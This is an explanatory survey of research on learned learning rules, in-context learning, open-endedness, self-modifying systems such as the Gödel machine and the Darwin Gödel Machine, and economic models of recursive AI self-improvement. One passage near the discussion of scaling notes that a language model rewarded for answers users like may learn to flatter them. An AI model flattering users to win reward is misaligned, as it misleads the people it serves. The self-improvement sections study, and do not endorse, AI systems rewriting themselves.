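Language models' training data may already include discussions of the standard tasks, and improving a rule-writing system on a handful of problems may only fit it to those problems. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen (unrelated to DiscoRL), which generates algorithm discovery tasks.

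Each task gives a rule-writing agent a working program with one or more parts removed. In one task, the agent must write the loss and the network for a reinforcement-learning program. It can test its code on the Ant and on the game Freeway, but it is scored on Pusher and the survival game Craftax, which it has not been told about. Other tasks ask for parts of image classifiers, language models or climate predictors.

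DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion tasks, but 97 billion of them belong to one of its 14 fields, multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each combination of which parts are removed and how the datasets are divided between practice and testing counts as a separate task, and this field has 17 datasets to divide. The median field has about 60,000 tasks.

DiscoBench is a small, fixed set of tasks for comparing agents. Each field has one task for every removable part and one with all the parts removed. Goldie and colleagues tested three openly available language models, with three attempts per task, and compared their solutions with the original code. They report Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins in head-to-head comparisons.

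| Author of the code | Attempts that gave a valid solution | Elo on practice datasets | Elo on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard code | – | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 65.7% | 1031 | 998 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52.0% | 892 | 931 |
| Devstral2 | 52.4% | 948 | 928 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 146-point deficit means that DeepSeek-v3.2's solution would beat the standard code about 30% of the time. The standard code is not a demanding baseline, because it consists of well-known methods that an agent could simply reproduce and that are often not the best ones for the dataset.

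Many attempts failed because of simple mistakes, such as syntax errors or code that assumed new data would have the same dimensions as the practice data. DeepSeek-v3.2 gave valid solutions in 71.3% of attempts with one part missing and 40.5% with all of them missing. Goldie and colleagues also repeated most of the single-part tasks until each model had three valid solutions, but even then no model was rated higher than the standard code.

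In a separate test on the quicker tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 started from either an empty file or the standard code. Starting with the standard code raised its success rate from 75.4% to 92.4%, but inspection suggested that many of the results stayed close to the original. o3-mini had shown the same pattern with PPO and Adam.

Goldie and colleagues then tried to improve the DeepSeek-v3.2 agent by changing its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the agent's prompt 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The table gives the Elo on unseen datasets:

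| Tasks used to tune the prompt | Fields that the tuning had used | Fields held out from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

More varied tasks gave better prompts, much as more varied environments had helped GROOVE and DiscoRL. In the fields used for tuning, the prompt from 30 tasks would beat the prompt from one task about 64% of the time. In the held-out fields, it would win about 56% of the time, and the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap. The four prompts in each column were rated only against one another, with an average of 1000, so 1067 cannot be compared with the standard code's 1144. These results do not show whether the better prompt narrowed that gap.

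Goldie and colleagues chose open models because of cost and reproducibility, and a stronger model might do much better on the same tasks. Sygkounas and colleagues ran their search with two commercial language models, and the best rule's score differed greatly between them.

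## Could a learned rule become a general problem solver?

Calling a learning rule "general" can mean that agents using it learn many kinds of task, that they learn those tasks faster than they would with hand-designed rules, or that they could solve problems of any kind.

The experiments have tested breadth most thoroughly. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) was discovered in toy environments and then trained agents on Atari games, and Disco103 trained agents on games unlike any used to discover it. On speed, DeepMind reports wins on large benchmarks, but smaller outside tests found both wins and losses. No experiment has tested the claim that a learned rule could solve any problem. In every study, people chose the observations, actions and reward, then trained the agent on a task they had prepared.

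A learning rule can work on many tasks without being able to solve every problem. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, call a learning algorithm general-purpose if it learns on a wide range of tasks, and they count ordinary gradient descent on a suitable loss as an example. PPO's loss also works on a wide range of tasks, but an agent that PPO has trained to hop is not a general problem solver.

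### No free lunch

One argument against general learners comes from a family of mathematical results. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider programs that search for good points by trying them one at a time. There are finitely many points, each with one of finitely many values, and a problem f is any assignment of values to points. For any two search algorithms a and b,

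Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where the sums run over all possible problems f, m is the number of different points tried, and d is the sequence of values found. Because the two sides agree for every sequence d, the algorithms also have the same average score, however one calculates a score from d.

An example with three boxes shows why. Boxes A, B and C stand in a row, and each holds a prize (1) or nothing (0), which makes eight possible arrangements. Two searchers each open A first and then one other box. The "sensible" searcher expects prizes to lie together, so it opens the neighbouring box B if A held a prize and C if it didn't. The "contrary" searcher does the opposite. The table shows what each finds in its second box.

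| Contents of A, B, C | Sensible | Contrary |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whatever A holds, four arrangements remain possible, and B and C each hold a prize in two of them. The searcher therefore learns nothing about the other boxes from opening A, so no way of using what A held can help.

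For learning rules, the argument would be that a rule that does better than chance on some tasks must do worse than chance on others. An outer loop could then only move good performance from one set of tasks to another.

But this conclusion assumes that all problems are equally likely. If prizes cluster, so that B never differs from both its neighbours, the arrangements 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 are ruled out. In the remaining six, the sensible searcher finds a prize 67% of the time and the contrary one 33%. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that if the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie exactly when every reshuffling of a problem's values among its points gives another problem in the set. The six arrangements fail this test, because swapping the contents of A and B in 0, 1, 1 gives 1, 0, 1. Igel and Toussaint add that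 very few sets pass it, and that the ones people meet in practice probably don't.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make a similar reply for supervised learning, where the corresponding theorem says that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen yes-or-no examples. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible data are random noise by this measure, since at most about one bit string in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets compress far more. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks learned the labels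 well enough that the researchers could prove they would generalise. A single learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore work in very different fields.

In reinforcement learning, an agent can also benefit from repeating what worked, whereas the theorem counts only new points. If the boxes were levers that always paid the same amount, an agent could pull A, then pull it again if it paid or try B if it didn't. Its second pull would pay 75% of the time across all eight arrangements. Even this depends on some structure, because each lever's payout has to stay the same.

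Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects that structure alone does not favour any algorithm. In a world that contained only 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, the contrary searcher would always find the prize and the sensible one never would. An algorithm has to match the structure that actually exists. Wolpert suggests identifying that structure by running algorithms on a sample of real problems and learning from the results. The outer loop of meta-learning does something similar.

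The same difficulty applies to the outer loop, which selects the rule that did best on its sample of tasks. This helps on new tasks only if they resemble the sample. Averaged over all possible worlds, choosing the rule that did worst would work equally well. Wolpert notes that no scientist would choose the worst performer, and that everyone who trusts hidden test data also assumes that new cases will resemble the sample. The theorems therefore rule out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but still allow one that learns most of what people care about. Whether an outer loop finds such a learner depends in practice on how closely its training tasks resemble the other problems people care about.

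### A learning algorithm inside the network

A competing line of research uses no separate learned rule. RL² already worked this way, adapting through its memory. When the memory is the input itself, such as the text a language model has read so far, this is called in-context learning. Kirsch and colleagues asked whether a network without special architecture could acquire a general learning algorithm this way. They used a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can refer back to everything earlier in its input.

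The tasks were all scrambled versions of one set of images of handwritten digits. For each task, a program drew a random matrix, multiplied every image by it to mix all the pixels together, and shuffled the ten labels, so the right answer for a 3 might be "7". The Transformer received the images one at a time, each with the correct label of the image before it, and predicted the current image's label. Gradient descent trained it to predict well at every position in the sequence. During meta-testing its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between the first image and the hundredth had to come from the examples in its input.

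What the network learned depended on the number of tasks:

- With few tasks, it memorised them. It did well on those tasks from the first image and gained nothing from further examples.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it was facing. Its predictions improved along the sequence, but only on tasks from meta-training.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it improved on scramblings it had never met, and on pictures of clothing as well as digits.

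The last change plausibly happens because memorising takes more capacity with each added task, while a learning procedure takes the same amount for any number of tasks. Scrambling the data also serves the same purpose as SymLA's design. No pixel or label has a fixed meaning across tasks, so the network gains little by treating any of them specially.

Kirsch and colleagues compared the Transformer with gradient descent and with VSML, an in-context learner that has symmetry built in. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after 99 examples, where guessing would give 10%.

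| Images | Transformer | VSML | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (newly scrambled) | 74 | 79 | 70 |
| Clothing | 62 | 68 | 51 |
| Japanese characters | 53 | 55 | 38 |
| Photographs of objects | 19 | 24 | 15 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 15 | 17 | 10 |

The gradient descent learner updated its weights once after each example, whereas ordinary training goes through the data many times. The comparison therefore shows that the Transformer learns well from a single pass, but not that it would outperform gradient descent given many passes. On photographs, none of the methods learned much from 99 examples.

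Memory size mattered more than the number of parameters. Networks of different designs performed similarly when they could carry the same amount of information from one example to the next, even if their parameter counts were very different. An LSTM, which has to fit everything into its hidden state, reached only 25% accuracy on the digits.

Training was also difficult. In one run the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. These plateaus lasted longer with more tasks, and with too many tasks the network was still stuck when training ended. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label order in a fraction of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first.

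All of this was supervised learning, in which the learner received the right answer after every guess. An agent has to explore to discover the right answers.

### Language agents that explore

A language model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one way of doing a task. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that trains a model to use early attempts to gather information. The model gets up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next, which becomes part of its input for the next attempt.

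LaMer's important change is to how training assigns credit. If solving the problem gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting within an attempt, ordinary training gives a failed first attempt a return of 0. LaMer adds the returns of later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt after the first, so the first attempt gets 0.6 if the second succeeds and 0.36 if only the third does. A failed attempt that reveals something useful can therefore receive credit. A hand-designed policy gradient method then updates the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model adapts only through the text in its input.

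Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the game MineSweeper and a simulated online shop. This table gives the percentage of problems solved within one, two and three attempts, with the best of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods for comparison.

| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
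| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and the shopping task, LaMer's model did worse than an ordinarily trained model on the first attempt and clearly better by the second, so ordinary training is better when only one attempt is allowed. Each new attempt starts from the same position, so a MineSweeper agent that hits a mine can remember where it was. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowledge of one particular board, although finding and using that knowledge is still a skill.

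Much of the improvement came from the reflections. When the model's input contained only the record of earlier attempts, it solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, fewer than with ordinary training. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4%. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) found the same pattern when it gave language models plain records of behaviour and the reward each had earned. Changing the rewards had a negligible effect on what the models did next compared with changing the recorded behaviour. A model that improves after reading its own history may therefore be copying what it reads rather than learning from reward. However, that paper tested raw records, while LaMer trains a model to interpret them in words.

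Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer in a text-based simulation of household chores, training on four kinds of chore and holding out two. On "cool an object and put it away", the model trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 42.8% for the untrained model. On "pick up two objects and put them away", the figures were 50.2%, 36.0% and 21.2%. These are large gains, but the held-out chores were similar to the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it away, and picking up a single object. Jiang and colleagues claim transfer to harder versions of a task and to fairly similar domains, and describe agents that adapt to completely new environments as a possibility.

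Training with LaMer used the same number of attempts as ordinary training but took about twice as long, because the attempts at one problem have to run in sequence.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Learned rule | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes as the agent learns | its weights | its memory, or the text in its input |
| Experience needed on a familiar kind of task | thousands to millions of steps | a few attempts or examples |
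| How long learning can continue | 20 million steps or more for each agent in DiscoRL's search | 100 examples for Kirsch and colleagues, three attempts for LaMer |
| Unfamiliar tasks | slow, but some rules work on new kinds of task | good near the training tasks, unreliable further away |

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies RL² as a method for "few-shot" problems and LPG as a method for "many-shot" problems, in which an agent may need thousands of episodes. Its example of a few-shot problem is a robot cook that has just arrived in a customer's home. The robot has to learn quickly where the cutlery is, but it can use what it learned in other kitchens. A robot given a job unlike anything in its training may have to practice for a long time.

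In-context learning is constrained by how much input it must process. Kirsch and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often process millions of inputs. A Transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length, so an input 1,000 times longer takes about a million times as much computation. Recurrent networks avoid this quadratic growth but may accumulate errors. A network's weights, unlike a Transformer's input, stay the same size however much experience they are trained on.

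In the direct comparisons in reinforcement learning, two learned rules, the GoalAnt loss and MetaGenRL's loss, transferred to unfamiliar tasks better than RL² did. But those RL² networks had trained on very few kinds of task, and the results with scrambled digits suggest that this was partly why they transferred worse.

*Vintix II* (2026) extends the in-context approach much further, using one Transformer for control tasks in ten domains. Given a few expert demonstrations of tasks it had not trained on, the model reached more than 75% of the expert's performance in four domains, including simulated driving. However, demonstrations make the problem much easier because the model can imitate the expert instead of finding a good policy by trial and error.

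A language model can also adapt to instructions, which a learned loss has no way to take in. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) counts following instructions as a form of in-context adaptation, alongside learning from examples. Telling an agent the goal can greatly reduce how much it has to explore.

Researchers can combine these routes. LaMer uses a policy gradient to change the weights during training and text to adapt afterwards. Jiang and colleagues designed it to work with any standard policy gradient method, so a discovered rule could in principle make the weight changes instead.

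### What a learning rule does not supply

An agent with a better learning rule learns more from each piece of experience, but what it learns also depends on what it already knows, what it is rewarded for and what experience it gets.

Prior knowledge made a large difference in one experiment by Kirsch and colleagues. Their Transformer got 19% of its predictions right on photographs of objects. They then repeated the meta-training on digits, but first passed all images through a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. Accuracy on the photographs of objects rose to about 45% with the same number of examples. The kind of meta-training was the same, and the improvement came from the features the other network had learned from photographs.

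The reward determines what the agent learns to do, and an agent with a faster learning rule will exploit a badly chosen reward sooner. Researchers have also tried to learn rewards, but learned rewards have the same trouble transferring to new tasks. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), a learned reward sped up training on variations of familiar tasks but had difficulty with new types of problem. Good rewards also seem to require prior knowledge. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that success on new robot-arm tasks fell markedly without built-in knowledge of subtasks, which the method describes by a verb and a noun.

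An agent's experience can be uninformative whatever learning rule it uses. For example, a lock might open only after 20 correct choices between left and right, with no sign of progress before then. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. Until the agent finds the right one, every return is zero, so the plain policy gradient doesn't change the policy. An agent whose rule avoided repeating sequences would still need about 500,000 attempts on average if all sequences were equally likely. If the combination were written on a note on the wall, an agent that could read it would be able to open the lock on its first attempt.

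People still choose the network, the step size and much else. Parker-Holder and colleagues list the update rule as one of many such choices, and note that many prominent results in reinforcement learning depend on heavy tuning and do not carry over to other domains.

### Would more varied tasks be enough?

The hopeful view is that generality is mostly a matter of scale. With enough tasks, the outer loop would find a rule that really learns because no alternative would be easier. A Transformer switched from memorising to learning when it was trained on more tasks, and GROOVE and DiscoRL improved with more varied environments. Two papers add evidence from agents that infer their task from experience. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that meta-reinforcement learning overfits when there are few training tasks and improves as the data become more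 diverse. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better results on new robot-arm tasks after training on a more diverse set.

The same robot-arm experiments also give reason for doubt, because entirely new tasks remained hard for every method tested, even after the more diverse training. Even a large set of tasks can lack variety. The 8,192 tasks that Kirsch and colleagues needed were all scrambled versions of one set of digits, and the resulting algorithm learned little about photographs.

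Variety also has a drawback, because a learner that must be ready for any task can assume little about the one in front of it. Scrambling the pixels made the Transformer more general, but it also removed the relationship between neighbouring pixels, which is useful for almost every real photograph. SymLA's bandit rules showed the same trade-off between breadth and skill. Adding tasks therefore helps most when they share structure with the problems the agent will eventually face.

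Kirsch and colleagues say it is not easy to generate tasks that are both diverse and structured like the real world. Completely random tasks would come close to the conditions of the no-free-lunch theorems, where past experience doesn't help predict what comes next. The filter that Gaspard applied to random games guarantees some learnable structure, but only of a kind that a hand-designed method can already use.

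## Could agents keep improving their own learning without end?

Once a search has found a learning rule, the rule stays fixed. Oh and colleagues use DiscoRL's finished rule to train new agents, and although the rule's memory adapts to each agent, its weights never change. For learning to keep improving, something would have to keep changing the rule, and the changes would have to keep helping.

### What "open-ended" means

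Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness for any system that produces a series of things, which they call artifacts. These could be game strategies, aircraft designs or learning rules. An observer looks at the artifacts in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error on artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it has two properties:

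- *Novelty.* For every t and every later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, less predictable artifacts lie ahead.
- *Learnability.* Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

For example, both conditions hold if the error always equals T − t. A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition, because once the observer knows that every pixel is random, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

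A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones, but it could never discover anything outside Go. A language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer who has learned to predict the dataset will eventually find nothing new.

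The definition does not require the artifacts to get better. A program could satisfy it by writing ever stranger learning rules, each a recognisable variation on earlier ones and none as good as PPO. The novelty can also shrink towards zero, as when errors rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on without ever reaching 1. Open-ended improvement therefore needs a measure of quality with no upper limit. The return on a fixed set of tasks often has a limit. In Catch, for example, an agent can do no better than catch every ball, and the number of steps it needs to learn the game cannot fall below zero.

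### What people still fix

In each of the searches for learning rules, people decided most of what the search could do:

| Search | What it maximised | What it could change | Where the tasks came from | How it made changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Policy Gradients | return after training | weights of a loss network | families of simulated robot tasks | evolution strategies (ES) |
| DiscoRL | agents' performance | weights of a meta-network | 103 environments that people designed | meta-gradient |
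| GREMLIN | agents' performance | weights of a meta-network | random games that passed a filter | meta-gradient |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | average score on five tasks | program code, with some techniques banned | standard benchmarks | a language model, with selection by score |

GREMLIN supplies games automatically, but a person wrote the generator and the filter. People also chose the tasks and the score for the language model, which can write almost any program.

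The discovered rules also leave the outer loop unchanged. If a search finds a rule that trains agents twice as fast, later training runs need less compute, but the search's method for changing rules does not improve. Someone could add another loop to improve the search, as Goldie and colleagues do for rule-writing agents in DiscoGen, where they call the result a meta-meta-loop. People then have to design that loop, which is itself fixed.

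### The case for continued improvement

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues that researchers should automate all of these choices. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, would start from simple ingredients and produce general AI by itself. Its three "pillars" would be learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which agents learn. Clune lists learned losses among the components such a system might discover, with Evolved Policy Gradients as the example.

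Clune's paper and the later results from DiscoRL support an argument with four premises:

- Learned components eventually replace hand-designed ones, and learning rules will follow.
- Biological evolution produced human intelligence, so a simple outer process can produce a general learner.
- Programs can generate new environments, so the supply of tasks need not run out.
- Discovered rules improve as the search gets more environments and more computing power.

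If all four are true, an outer loop with enough computing power might keep finding better learners. Clune thinks this path is more likely than hand design to reach general AI first, but says he is very uncertain. He treats endless innovation as a separate goal, because one search could produce general AI and then stop, while another could produce new music forever without becoming intelligent.

The history of computer vision supports the premise about learned components. Researchers first wrote vision programs by hand, then combined hand-made feature detectors with machine learning, and from about 2012 trained whole networks that did better. But a learned component can only take forms that its designers allowed. DiscoRL's meta-network can only set targets for an agent's outputs, so it has no obvious way to represent a rule like CG-FPD, which plans with a learned model of the environment.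 More computing power would allow a more thorough search of the same possible rules, but it wouldn't add new ones.

The advance from Learned Policy Gradient to DiscoRL shows how much depends on the space of possible rules that people design. Much of what was new in DiscoRL was a larger space. Writing rules as program code makes the space far larger, but language models have mostly stayed close to rules that people already knew. Clune accepts that researchers would still have to supply some ingredients, such as the kinds of neuron, but bets that they would need to supply fewer.

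Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, so Clune calls it an existence proof. But one success doesn't show how likely the outcome was, and Clune calls the computation involved unfathomable. Evolution also worked very differently from a meta-gradient, because it had no target and kept a vast number of species going at once, each of which could create opportunities for others. Gazelles, for example, made cheetahs possible, and cheetahs became a home for microorganisms.

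Clune himself gives reasons to doubt that a search can reach an ambitious goal by always moving towards higher scores. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting the best scorers on IQ tests, because all the bacteria would score zero. Pursuing higher scores can also lead a search away from its goal. Engineers rewarded for heating food a little faster would not have invented the microwave oven, which came from work on radar.

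DiscoRL's search is open to this objection. It improves a single meta-network in small steps, each meant to raise the agents' performance fairly soon. Such a search would tend to miss rules that work badly at first but lead to new kinds of rules, so it seems unlikely to produce endless innovation. Small steps can still produce large changes, as when Learned Policy Gradient started with meaningless predictions and discovered bootstrapping by meta-gradient.

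As a remedy, Clune favours "quality diversity" algorithms, which keep the best solution of each type instead of only the best overall, though he does not object to meta-gradients as such. A search for walking robots might keep the fastest tall one and the fastest short one. If a variant of the tall robot is short and faster than the current short one, it replaces that robot. Progress in one category can therefore help the search escape a dead end in another. A version for learning rules might keep the best rule that uses planning, the best that uses no value estimate, and so on.

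Clune calls the generation of environments the least understood of the three pillars. His group's first attempt, POET, creates obstacle courses for a simulated walking robot. It copies a course that some agent can already handle, changes the copy slightly, and keeps it only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. POET also moves agents between courses, and sometimes the newcomer gets past an obstacle that had defeated the agent trained there. But each course is just a short list of numbers for the roughness of the ground, the width of gaps and the height of tree stumps. Hughes and colleagues expect progress to stop once agents can cross every course those numbers can describe.

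A neural network could in principle generate any environment, but it would need a measure of which ones are worth generating, and Clune says he doesn't know what that measure should be. His most promising suggestion is to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than new agents do, but still have something to learn. GREMLIN's random games and DiscoGen's generated tasks also provide more environments, though neither has yet produced learning rules that generally beat the standard ones.

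DiscoRL's improvement with more environments and experience is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it covers a limited range. Performance was still rising at 103 environments, and it could level off at 1,000 or keep rising for much longer.

Scaling up the search also leaves people to design the rewards. A game comes with a score, but most useful work does not. A language model rewarded for answers that users like may learn to flatter those users, and a better learning rule would not prevent this.

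### Removing the outer loop

Some researchers have tried to avoid a fixed outer loop by letting a system change the part of itself that makes the changes. The most ambitious design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any of its own code. *Gödel Machines* explains that the program does this only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The initial program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself and the goal.

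The machine must prove that making the change now is better than continuing to search for others. Suppose it earns 10 points an hour and has 100 hours left. A rewrite would raise this to 12 points an hour, for a total of 1,200, but delete the proof searcher. If the axioms imply that another ten hours of searching would find a program that earns 15 points an hour, waiting would give 10 × 10 + 90 × 15 = 1,450 points. The machine therefore cannot prove that it should accept the first rewrite, so it keeps searching. This is why Schmidhuber describes every accepted rewrite as globally optimal in his theorem.

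The Gödel machine's guarantee depends on what people put in at the start. According to *2006* (2007), the user chooses the utility function, which defines success, and the axioms include whatever is known about the environment. The machine is also limited to improvements it can prove are useful. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That is true, but people often adopt improvements without a proof. They kept PPO's clip because it worked in experiments, and nobody can prove from axioms that a learned loss will help on an unfamiliar game. The main results on the Gödel machine are theorems, not measurements of a working system.

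Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) built and tested something much simpler in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. Their neural network changes all its own weights, including the weights that determine the changes. Because a network has far more weights than outputs, it produces two short lists of numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. For a square layer with 32 units, two lists of 32 numbers give 1,024 products, one for each weight.

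No outer optimiser adjusts the weights. Instead, the program works like this:

1. It starts with one random network and runs it on the task for 1,000 steps, while the network changes itself.
2. It stores the changed network along with the average reward it earned.
3. It picks a stored network, strongly favouring those with high rewards, and runs it for another 1,000 steps.
4. It stores the result and repeats.

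On a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, this method found a network that always chose the right arm after about 40 rounds. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On CartPole, the self-changing networks improved faster than hill climbing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had favoured networks that were good at both balancing the pole and improving themselves. The advantage may instead come from the products changing many weights in a coordinated way, which could work better than independent noise even if the networks never get better at changing themselves. A comparison with random noise of the same form would have been more informative.

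In a third test, the good and bad arms swapped places at random times. Only the networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch arms.

These are very small problems, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation minimalistic. The best networks balanced the pole in CartPole for only about 100 steps, while PPO and the other standard methods that Sygkounas and colleagues tested all got perfect scores. People still chose the task, the architecture and the rule that gives better networks more running time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that last rule is itself a simple outer optimiser.

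They also prove that a network gains no fundamental ability by changing its own weights. A large enough network with a memory, such as RL²'s, can store a copy of those weights and imitate every change. Self-changing weights matter only if no outer loop is available to set them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software, including its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it modify itself, and tests the new version on programming problems. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

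These gains are much larger than those on the two-armed bandit, and the tasks are much more useful. The test also fits the goal well, because an agent that is better at programming should be better at reprogramming itself. But the language model's weights stayed fixed, so the agent improved its tools and working methods but not how the model learns. People also wrote the procedure for choosing agents from the archive, and scores on the benchmarks can't exceed 100%.

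### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Self-improvement could also happen without an agent rewriting its own learning rule. AI systems already help people develop the next generation of AI, and better systems may help more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how strong this feedback would have to be.

Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if a 1% increase in efficiency raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%, with researchers and computing power held constant. Suppose efficiency doubles. If it then improves 2.5 times as fast in absolute terms, its percentage growth rate has risen by a quarter. If it improves only 1.5 times as fast, the growth rate has fallen by a quarter, and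 progress fades unless people add more resources.

The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, or about 6.5 points per unit of the natural log of efficiency. The product of the return to research, the 6.5 points, and the proportional rise in research effort per point exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

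To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. The best public model they consider scores 16 points above the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when evidence of any benefit was inconclusive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They add that the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.

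The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if the engineers' true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to about 4%, below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold.

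Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They cite a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share it is hard to tell how much research this represents.

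Even a self-sustaining acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe such episodes as growth spurts. Suppose training a model requires two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, and eliminating its computing needs entirely cuts the total to 50. Overall efficiency cannot more than double unless the other stage also improves. A discovered learning rule has the same limit, because it improves only part of the process that produces a capable system.

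Shortages of data or computing power for experiments could also end an acceleration. AI might instead improve rapidly at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while its broader abilities improve slowly. Economic growth could relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data, but that feedback is slower, and the calibration doesn't include it.

Fast progress therefore does not by itself show that AI is driving its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with another mathematical model, in which more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Self-amplification can also start before anyone notices progress accelerating. If laboratories share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even though no single laboratory is.

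These estimates are about AI systems that help people with many kinds of research, and none measures learned losses or discovered rules such as Disco103. The closest parallel to those systems is a language model that writes learning rules.

### When the objective is learned

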